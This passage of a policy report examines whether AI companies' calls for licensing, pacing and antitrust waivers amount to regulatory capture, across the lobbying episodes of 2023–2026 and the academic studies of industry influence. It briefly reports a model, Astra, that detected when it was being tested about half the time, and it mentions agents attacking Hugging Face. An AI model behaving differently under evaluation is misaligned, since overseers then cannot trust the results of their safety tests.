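The two papers largely agree about competition behind the frontier. Vipra and Korinek expect it to be intense, and Goldstein and Salib think it limits what the leaders can charge. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model would cost $125 million after two years and about $31 million after 40 months. A $10 million licence would add 1 percent to the original developer's cost, 8 percent for a follower two years behind and 32 percent for one 40 months behind.

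So the reply is mostly right about companies trying to build the world's best model and mostly wrong about the followers that keep its price down. A licence that covered only frontier models, with a threshold that rose as they improved, would add little to the existing barrier, but one with a fixed ability threshold would gradually cover the followers too. Goldstein and Salib's argument could fail if leading developers became much better at hiding their methods or if improvements in training slowed down, because followers would then have more trouble catching up, with or without a licence.

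### Whether the authors' own firms would gain

When *The Coming Wave* came out, Inflection was a newcomer with a closed chatbot and few sales, and it had plans for 22,000 advanced Nvidia chips. If each chip sustained 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, about 40 percent of its rated speed, the cluster would have reached the EU's threshold in about 13 days and California's in just over four months. A law requiring licences above either threshold would therefore have applied to Inflection unless the law exempted companies with low revenue.

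Inflection could have afforded the $10 million, which was less than 1 percent of what it had just raised. It would have gained an advantage over start-ups that had not yet raised a billion dollars, but not over Google, which had more lawyers and could live on other income while it waited. Inflection would have benefited most clearly from a ban on powerful open models, which would have removed free competitors without burdening it. Its investor Nvidia had less to gain from a ban, since open models give more companies a reason to buy chips.

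The same proposals suit Microsoft, Suleyman's present employer, less well. It can easily afford a licence, but a capital tax would hit its many data centres, and it earns money from hosting open models.

Hoffman proposes early release, Clegg a treaty, Karp defence contracts and Smith a testing rule, and each proposal also suits firms its author knows. Hoffman and Karp would benefit further from open competition among developers, because cheap, widely available models would help Hoffman's drug-discovery start-up, and Karp's Palantir builds on models that others supply. *Genesis* is a partial exception, because its proposal to publish training methods would hurt OpenAI, which Mundie advises. *The Age of AI* is too general to favour any particular firm.

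This pattern supports Ng's suspicion that executives' proposals follow their interests, but only Suleyman's main proposals would shut out competitors directly. The pattern could also arise without self-interest, because people who have spent years building a company usually believe in how it works and would probably recommend its methods even if they had sold their shares.

### Designs that would favour incumbents less

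Exempting small companies is the simplest change, and California and New York have largely done it. The drawback is that a developer with few customers can still build a dangerous model. New York's original bill covered some smaller models derived from large ones through a process called distillation, but it too applied only to developers that spent heavily on computing. Exemptions can also widen during drafting. According to a California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold and dropping independent audits that would have been required from 2030. The higher revenue threshold spared mid-sized developers, but the largest ones also avoided the audits.

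A better exemption might depend on both the developer's revenue and the model's abilities. Developers of any size would have to secure a model that a test showed could help with, say, biological weapons, while the reporting duties would apply only to large companies. Small developers would still have to run the test, so the government might need to provide it free.

Publicly funded auditors would remove the fixed cost that makes audits hard on small developers. *Certified Safe* proposes using fees from applicants to subsidise small and new firms. The FDA got $2.4 billion of its $4.6 billion medical safety budget from such fees in 2024. If the fee rose with revenue, OpenAI and Google would pay for most of the system. *Certified Safe* warns that an agency that depends on fees may become too friendly with the companies that pay them.

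Relying on public auditors could reduce safety because they may be less expert than private ones. *Certified Safe* cites a 2020 survey in which only about 5 percent of people with doctorates in AI worked in government. If agencies cannot match industry salaries, their auditors may miss problems that a well-paid private team would find. Public auditors could also fall behind, and officials would then have to either delay new models or check them less carefully.

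Hadfield would begin with registration instead of licensing. Developers of frontier models would confidentially tell the government each model's size, the data they had used, the tests they had run and the risks they knew of. They would not have to meet a safety standard or run any particular test, so registration should cost small developers little. It would also give officials the knowledge to write better rules later. However, a developer could register a dangerous model and release it. Hadfield answers that the government could suspend the registration if it found a serious enough risk, and buyers would then have to stop using the model. That power would make registration work more like a licence, although the government would have to act after release instead of before it.

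Hadfield also proposes, with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, a market of competing private regulators. The government would set a goal, for example that a model must not help a terrorist group build a biological weapon more than existing tools do. Licensed private regulators would design the tests, and each developer would have to hire one of these regulators. An incumbent would find it harder to shape a single official standard to its own advantage, and a regulator that specialised in small developers could charge them less.

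The weakness of this design is that developers choose who regulates them. One contract with OpenAI or Google could be worth more to a private regulator than a hundred contracts with start-ups, so the regulator would have a strong reason not to upset the larger customer. Rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that graded the risky securities they created. Hadfield replies that a private regulator would lose its whole business if the government withdrew its licence, but admits that the design depends entirely on how well the government supervises. Supervision works best when failures are frequent enough to count, as with car accidents, whereas the government might not discover that a regulator had been too lenient about biological weapons until someone had used one.

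The last alternative is to hold developers liable for harm instead of licensing them. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that SB 53 does not do this. Erickson's column argues that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can easily afford, while liability grows with what a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more. The argument is sound for companies that sell access to closed models, because the one with the most customers will usually face the most claims.

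Relying on liability gives up the chance to stop a disaster before it happens, and a small company could not pay for the damage from a very large one. It also favours open models less than Erickson's argument suggests. If developers had to pay for any harm done with a published model, Meta would risk billions in profits over misuse it could not stop, so it might well stop publishing its models. A Chinese developer with no assets in the United States would have much less to fear from an American court. To keep Meta publishing, a liability law would have to limit the company's responsibility for what others did with altered copies, and some victims of those copies would then have nobody to sue.

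## What AI companies did when rules were proposed

Between 2023 and 2026, the largest AI companies acted in ways that fit three different motives, occasionally in the same month. A company that wants licensing to keep out competitors would push hardest for it when a legislature is ready to create it, and would oppose exemptions for small rivals. A company that wants to weaken the rules, known as weakening capture, would praise regulation in general but fight the particular bill. An executive who sincerely fears the technology would accept binding rules on their own company and take some precautions before any law requires them.

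### Altman's licence and Microsoft's data centres

Altman made the best-known request for licensing on 16 May 2023, at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing. He proposed an agency that would license AI work above some level of capability and revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. The agency would test models for specific abilities, such as copying themselves out of their developers' control, and outside experts would carry out audits. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies pleading with Congress to regulate them.

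Altman also told the senators that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects. Six days later he and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that developers below a high capability threshold should need neither licences nor audits. That exemption would have covered nearly every company then competing on price, though a rich newcomer like Inflection would soon have lost it, as would smaller firms once training got cheaper. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman and also wanted an agency, warned that the requirements could become heavy enough to keep out small companies without making anything safer.

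Microsoft went further on 25 May. In a plan called *Governing AI*, which Smith presented, it asked for licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that ran them. A licensed model could have run only in a licensed data centre, so a start-up would have had to license its own data centre as well as its model, or rent computing from a company with a licensed data centre. Microsoft was one of the few companies likely to have such a data centre. It would have had to meet the security standards too, but no other request from a large AI company has come so close in form to regulatory capture that bars new entrants.

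Google had as much to fear from new competitors as Microsoft did, yet it opposed a single AI agency. In June 2023 it told the Commerce Department that it preferred a "hub-and-spoke" system, in which a central technical body advises the existing regulators of medicine, banking and other fields. Christina Montgomery of IBM had told the hearing where Altman testified that regulators should control particular uses of AI, and in September IBM's chief executive urged Congress not to create a licensing regime. Both positions suited the companies that took them, since Google already dealt with many of those regulators and IBM sold businesses tools that worked with open models. But incumbents clearly disagreed about whether licensing would benefit them.

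The idea got furthest in Congress that September, when Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licences and an independent body to issue them. Smith supported it at a hearing. It never became law, and there is no public sign that the industry campaigned for it as heavily as it later campaigned against state laws.

By May 2025 Altman had reversed his position, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. DeepSeek's cheap model had appeared four months earlier, so a barrier to competitors would have been worth more to OpenAI than in 2023, and a company that cared only about keeping rivals out should have pushed harder for one. But the new administration disliked AI regulation, so OpenAI had little to gain by asking for a rule it could not get.

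### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

While Altman was asking Washington for licences, his company was trying to lighten the European Union's AI Act. The draft put its heaviest duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and some legislators wanted to treat general-purpose models as high-risk whatever their use. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify these models as high-risk, but it gave their developers separate, lighter duties. In May 2023 Altman had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he withdrew the threat within days.

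This fits weakening capture well, since OpenAI asked in private for a lighter rule and got one. But proving capture would also require evidence that its paper helped cause the change, and much larger companies wanted the same thing. Altman could reply that his two requests were consistent because he feared future models, not GPT-3. The requests also suited OpenAI, because a licence for future models would not have burdened it that year, while the European duties would have applied to products it was already selling.

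Later in 2023 the French start-up Mistral lobbied against the Act's duties on general-purpose models, and the French government backed it. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that an entrant will fight such rules harder than the incumbents do, but one would expect the same if Mistral simply had less money for compliance.

### California's two bills

California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the first serious American attempt to bind developers of frontier models. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and pay outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Meta argued that it would discourage the release of open models. OpenAI argued in a letter that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill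 would drive engineers out of California. Wiener answered that Congress had not acted and that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill in its letter.

Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered xAI. Anthropic asked for amendments, including the removal of a proposed new state agency and of most penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. The legislature accepted many of them, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*, a Croatian report from October 2025, describes Anthropic as having opposed the bill. It omits the August letter, though Anthropic did weaken the bill. A company hoping to use a regulator against its competitors would have had little reason to ask the legislature to remove the new agency.

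Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires disclosure from developers instead of imposing liability. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it".

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal pre-emption of state laws (2025) |
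|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Accepted it after passage | Asked for it |
| Google | Opposed | No public support | Asked for it |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a step in the right direction | Lobbied for it |
| Microsoft | Little public role | No public support | Lobbied for it |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then cautiously favourable | Supported | Opposed it without a federal law in place |

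After Anthropic supported SB 53, Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of causing a frenzy of state regulation that hurt start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that he would have preferred a national standard and that simple rules with thresholds protecting start-ups could help everyone, according to The Decoder. Clark's argument was stronger on this bill, since SB 53 exempts small developers from most of its duties. Anthropic's support may have reflected sincere concern, but it is not strong evidence of it, because the company already published most of what the law requires and so gave up little.

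Sacks had his own business interests in AI. Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded, backed the AI start-up Vultron in July 2025, and tportal reported that a press release for the deal mentioned his White House job.

### Pre-emption and campaign money

OpenAI objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that Washington should make the rules. In March 2025 it proposed that the federal government override state AI laws for companies that entered a voluntary partnership with federal officials. Its objection would have been more convincing if it had asked for binding federal rules instead. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the Financial Times reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were lobbying for it. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

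This episode is the clearest example of weakening capture. The ban would have removed existing duties without replacing them. Companies that disagreed about open models and licences could all support it, as Moss and Carpenter would have expected. The 2025 proposal contained no national law, although a company may honestly prefer a single national law to 50 state ones.

Election spending follows the same pattern. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others. It opposes state AI laws, and one of its early targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own committees. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. According to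 tportal, Anthropic also spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter but less than Meta or Google.

Ng's 2023 charge describes one side of this contest, but most of the money that AI companies and their investors have put into politics seems to have gone to preventing rules.

### What Amodei asked for in 2026

The most detailed proposals from any AI executive are in three essays that Amodei published on his website in 2026. In 2023 he had asked the Senate for a regime of testing and auditing, but he explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, that Anthropic then settled for supporting transparency laws. He says nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so early laws might have required useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar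 Illinois bill. Amodei became convinced that it was time for binding rules after the company's Mythos model proved very good at finding security flaws.

The June essay proposes a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration. A public agency, or a private body that the government authorises and inspects, would test every model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release or reverse it, but only for those four risks and with protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their models' weights and report incidents promptly.

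A power to block is weaker than a licence because it lets a developer act unless the government objects. But the difference mostly disappears if the law makes developers wait for the test result before release. Sacks made this point in August, when Amodei and Hassabis were backing a regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a hostile account that quotes him at length, he called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected models to wait in a queue while China caught up.

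Amodei would regulate applications of AI less strictly than models, which is nearly the opposite of Ng's advice to regulate applications and leave models alone. In medicine, energy and materials, he worries more that regulators will be too slow than that they will miss a danger, and he wants drug agencies to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. Faster drug approval would help companies that sell models to drug makers, but Amodei's strictest rules would fall on Anthropic's own main product. He also suggests that if AI permanently destroys many jobs, governments could fund income support by taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains. Like Suleyman's capital tax, such taxes would hurt large AI companies, and nobody was close to enacting them.

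In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower AI progress. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, an arrangement Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would let developers do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

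A reader can take that phrase as a practical point or as an admission of self-interest. A slowdown will not last if it ruins the companies that join it, so any workable plan has to protect them from the companies that do not. But a plan that preserves everyone's commercial position also preserves the leader's, and Karpf (2026) complains in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was already winning the race it wanted to slow. Like Amodei, Karpf thinks competition between the companies makes AI more dangerous, but he does not think the industry should police itself.

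On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the argument into principles for legislation. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed private bodies would test it. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a critical commentary, points out that under the plan the government could block training and internal use as well as release. That brings the plan close to the licence to train that Suleyman wanted. Amodei also proposes embedded evaluators and a general pacing of the frontier.

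The other principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. He compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Its effect on competition depends on which models it covers. If it applies only to a model that advances the whole frontier, the leader's lead shrinks because its followers can keep working during the wait. If every large developer has to wait after every new model, the leader keeps its lead. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thought rules of this kind would let incumbents write the terms and shut out newcomers. He also objected that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would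 control it.

### The charge of a cartel

Sacks gave his fullest reply on 13 September, two days after the first pacing essay, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and so needed nobody's permission, and that if they refused to act without their preferred regulations, the public would know that it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". He also said the companies had commercial reasons for caution, because a destructive cyberattack by one of their models would expose them to enormous lawsuits and because customers prefer models that behave predictably.

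Sacks's argument depends on the duopoly, because two companies can slow down without losing much if nobody else is close. But Freedom Bunker reported that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. With Google this close, a company that slowed down alone would risk losing customers and researchers. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives this risk as the reason no company wants to slow down first, even if all would prefer a general slowdown.

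An agreement to slow down raises a competition problem even if everyone is sincere. Suppose two laboratories each spend $5 billion on a new model every six months. If they agreed to wait nine months between models, each would save about $3.3 billion a year, and neither would lose customers to the other. They would save the money whether or not they used the extra time for safety. The saving would last only as long as nobody else overtook them, so the agreement would be worth much more to them if regulation also kept others out.

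Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that the two requests together sound like "moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, called the plan the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape AI regulation. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported similar doubts among lawmakers.

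Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, and said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing it for weeks.

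Several antitrust officials agreed with Lehane. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law does not prohibit genuine collaboration on safety, and the division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concern. These assurances cover less than Amodei wants. Mondaq explains that the government's 2014 policy on sharing cybersecurity information lets competitors exchange technical details of threats, but does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Amodei therefore faced a real legal obstacle to an agreed speed limit, though Ferguson had good reason to be wary of removing it. The companies would not need such an agreement if Congress set the limit by law.

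### Who would inspect the companies

Evaluators embedded in AI companies would see the companies' secrets and could damage the companies' reputations, so it matters who pays and chooses the evaluators. The first essay names METR, a non-profit organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems and investigated the Hugging Face attack. Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR says it takes no money from AI companies but gets some from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that some of Anthropic's investors are also major donors to AI safety groups.

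These ties are a good reason not to make METR the only inspector, especially of Anthropic's competitors, but they do not show that METR's findings are wrong. The plan in the June essay does not need METR, because it would also let a government agency or competing private bodies do the testing. In practice, few other groups have both the skill and the laboratories' trust. Lambert, Sun and Schneider discussed this difficulty in the podcast episode *ModelTalk*, which refers to METR's "monopoly on trust".

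An evaluator paid by the company has a more obvious conflict. The American Conservative reported that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. The federal government's testing centre, CAISI, has had about $10 million, a twentieth of that yearly amount. If Congress wants inspectors who are independent of the companies and their investors, it will have to spend far more.

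Evaluators have also received less access than promised. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment within a day, but thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a newsletter post sympathetic to strict regulation, concludes that neither company has given evaluators everything an employee can see, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. That reason is understandable, but a company with something to hide would also give it.

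On 29 September the government chose a milder arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did Brockman for OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign. Each signatory company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent auditor and oversight by a committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, so each company can choose its own.

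The six signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards that might later become law. This could affect competition more than the promises themselves, because companies outside the group may one day have to follow rules drafted by the largest developers and their main chip supplier. The arrangement required no lobbying of Congress. For now, the accord places no burden on entrants and very little on the signatories.

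### OpenAI's new position and the bills in Congress

OpenAI moved back towards regulation in the autumn of 2026. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, published by the partisan newsletter Malone News, reports that on 9 September Lehane published an essay calling for mandatory national safety rules and endorsing four California bills. It describes the whole campaign as a case of capture and compares it with the American meat inspection law of 1906. The big Chicago packers supported federal inspection, which helped them sell meat in Europe, but successfully insisted that taxpayers pay the inspectors. Their smaller competitors then had to meet the same federal requirements.

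The comparison with meatpacking shows that an industry can want a rule and still fight over paying for it. It is less useful as a prediction, because the AI laws that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed mostly apply to very large developers, whereas federal meat inspection also applied to small packers.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI had already suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. thezvi reported in *AI #196* that the company published its own figures and invited others to do the same. This choice of measure could shift the burden between competitors, because perplexity mostly reflects the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. A limit based on it would bind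 a company less if its strength lay in later training.

By then members of Congress had put forward three major bills, none of which had passed. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July as a federal version of the California and New York laws. thezvi noted in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill's full licensing scheme applied only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending, and that the bill would have permanently overridden state laws. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, much as Altman proposed in 2023. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others.

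In his second pacing essay, Amodei takes two positions that a company seeking protection from competitors would probably not take. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and he opposes any weakening of developers' liability for harm. Townhall had complained that the first essay did not mention product liability, and Sacks had accused the companies of wanting an approval process to replace it. In passages quoted by thezvi, Amodei now writes that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Lawfare noted in January that he had also argued for sparing smaller companies that are not at the frontier. He did not need to make these concessions to get a licensing law, and Anthropic would have gained more from a licence that protected it from lawsuits.

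### What the delays cost

Voluntary restraint can be better evidence of a company's motives than an essay if the company gives something up. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if the work was not ready. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and barred the use of each new model that advances the frontier in capabilities research for 14 days.

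Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, argues that all this did Anthropic very little harm. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. Anthropic's prospectus for its share listing, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The company had released its latest models ten days before the shares began trading on 19 November. On the morning the delay made headlines, the shares rose about 7 percent, though index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason.

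The prospectus also helps Anthropic's case, as the blog's author partly accepts. A false statement there could lead to legal penalties, so the delay was probably real. The document also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic down compared with competitors and reduce its revenue. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic seems to have given up more by its earlier decision to hold back Mythos from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result.

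Even an expensive delay at one company doesn't stop its competitors from working. Amodei's answer, which The American Conservative quotes from the September essay, is that the most effective way to set the pace is to regulate every American frontier company, including those unwilling to cooperate.

OpenAI's record on restraint is uneven. After finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, which Rodriguez calls an expensive decision. About half the time, the model detected that it was in a test, and the testers told OpenAI they could not say whether it was safe, but OpenAI released it. Since 2025, the company's safety rules have also allowed it to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without them.

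### Which motive fits which conduct

The same company can fit different explanations in different years, so it makes more sense to classify acts than companies.

| Conduct | Explanation it fits best | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2023 plan for licensed models and data centres | Entry-barring capture | Worry about security, since Microsoft would have had to meet the standards too |
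| OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act | Weakening capture | A belief that only later models would be dangerous |
| The campaign for pre-emption without a federal law | Weakening capture | Dislike of 50 different sets of state rules |
| Anthropic's support for liability and stronger state laws | Sincere concern | A cheap promise while Congress passes nothing |
| Anthropic holding back Mythos | Sincere concern | Fear of lawsuits or damage to its reputation |
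| Altman's 2023 request for a licence | Unclear | Either a barrier to rivals or real worry about future models |
| Amodei's plan for an agreed slowdown | Unclear | Either a cartel or the only way to slow a race safely |

Ng's and Sacks's accusations centre on the two unclear cases. In both, an executive asked for something that would reduce a danger, if the danger is real, and would also help his company against some competitors. More quotations from the executives would not settle whether they were sincere, because a cynical executive would say much the same things in public.

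In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI research. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The number of signatures makes it hard to believe that chief executives invented the worry to influence regulators. But many of the signatories probably own shares in their employers, and the letter asked only for tools, which would not by themselves slow anyone down.

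How companies respond to the bills now before Congress could be better evidence of their motives. A company that wants to keep out competitors should ask for the licence to cover smaller developers and to replace liability, while one that fears a disaster should ask for free testing for small companies and accept that it can be sued. Federal lobbying reports will show which bills each company worked on, but the law does not require companies to disclose which clauses they tried to change or whether they supported or opposed a bill.

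## What studies of AI companies' influence have found

A critic can pick lobbying episodes to support almost any account of the companies' motives. Researchers have tried to avoid this by gathering evidence more systematically from policy experts, news reports and the comments people send to regulators. They mostly found companies trying to weaken or avoid rules, which differs from Ng's charge. But none set out to test that charge, and their methods would miss some evidence for it.

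### Barriers to entry or weaker rules

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports on 17 anonymous interviews about American AI policy that Wei conducted in January and February 2024. He spoke to one current and one former congressional staff member, five researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe. He asked what outcomes would amount to regulatory capture and which methods of influence companies were using.

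Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said developers weren't yet trying to build barriers against competitors because they hadn't found a way to make money from their products. That reason no longer holds, given how much OpenAI has earned since. The other, an economist, said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars, which is a better argument but applies only to companies at the frontier.

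The former congressional staff member came closer to Ng's view, suggesting that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. These companies would then avoid new spending while their competitors paid to catch up, which is a simple form of raising rivals' costs.

Wei and colleagues complain that people who discuss capture in AI often consider only the classical model, in which monopolists seek over-regulation to keep others out. They also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser's interests, citing Andreessen, LeCun and Delangue among their examples. Most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had.

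The choice of interviewees may have affected these results. Wei found them through lists of experts, web searches and referrals, and contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. None of the interviewees were start-up founders or open-weight developers, who would have had the most reason to complain about barriers to entry. The interviews also took place before the fight over SB 1047 and long before Amodei's 2026 proposals.

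### The channels companies use

Wei showed the interviewees a list of methods and asked which mattered most in AI policy. These were the most common answers.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and other events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and access to computing | 10 |
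| Information management | Withholding facts from officials, or choosing which to share | 9 |
| Status | Winning deference through technical expertise or fame | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists, or paying for coverage | 7 |

The figures reflect which methods experts noticed and do not measure whether those methods worked. A list can also prompt people to mention methods they would not have thought of themselves. Some answers soon became outdated. Only four experts considered donations and gifts an important channel, a year and a half before the super PAC Leading the Future started.

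In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for methods of influence in news reports. Seven experts discussed the news weekly for over ten months. The team combined their notes with research on tobacco, oil and drug companies to produce a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence through the market, evasion of the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate.

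The team then applied the list to 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection the experts had built. For the other 75, they searched Google News for periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters articles, because an earlier analysis had rated Reuters the most reliable source. They filtered the titles by keyword, which left 683 articles, then selected 181 by hand and sampled 75 of those.

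Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label that one of them still thought the evidence did not support. Discussion can correct oversights, but because the two coders agreed so little at first, another team using the same list might have reached rather different totals.

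The final count was 249 instances in 89 of the 100 articles. The most common category was influence on knowledge and public debate, followed by evasion of the law. The coders found companies disregarding existing laws in 17 percent of articles and misinterpreting them in 14 percent, mostly laws on competition, privacy, copyright and employment.

Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles in the experts' collection but 3 percent of those from Reuters. The experts chose articles about regulation and capture, while Reuters covered daily events, and most lobbying happens out of reporters' sight. The difference suggests that these frequencies are not a reliable measure of what companies do.

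The list also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of capture at issue in the dispute over the executives' books. It includes using a monopoly to set standards and putting economic pressure on competitors, but not asking a government to license competitors. A coder would have labelled both Microsoft's request for licensed data centres and a request to repeal a rule as lobbying. In any case, the Reuters sample begins in October 2023, after Altman and Microsoft made their best-known requests for licences.

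Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any mechanism changed a regulation, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. Their counts alone do not support that conclusion, because lobbying for a good law counts the same as lobbying for a bad one.

### Arguments for fewer rules

The same articles give better evidence about what companies and their allies say in public. In 49 of them, the coders found arguments they thought served to justify capture, which they grouped into 11 types. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 percent of all articles) and that it is red tape (15 percent). Others appealed to the national interest or competitiveness, or complained that the rules were inconsistent.

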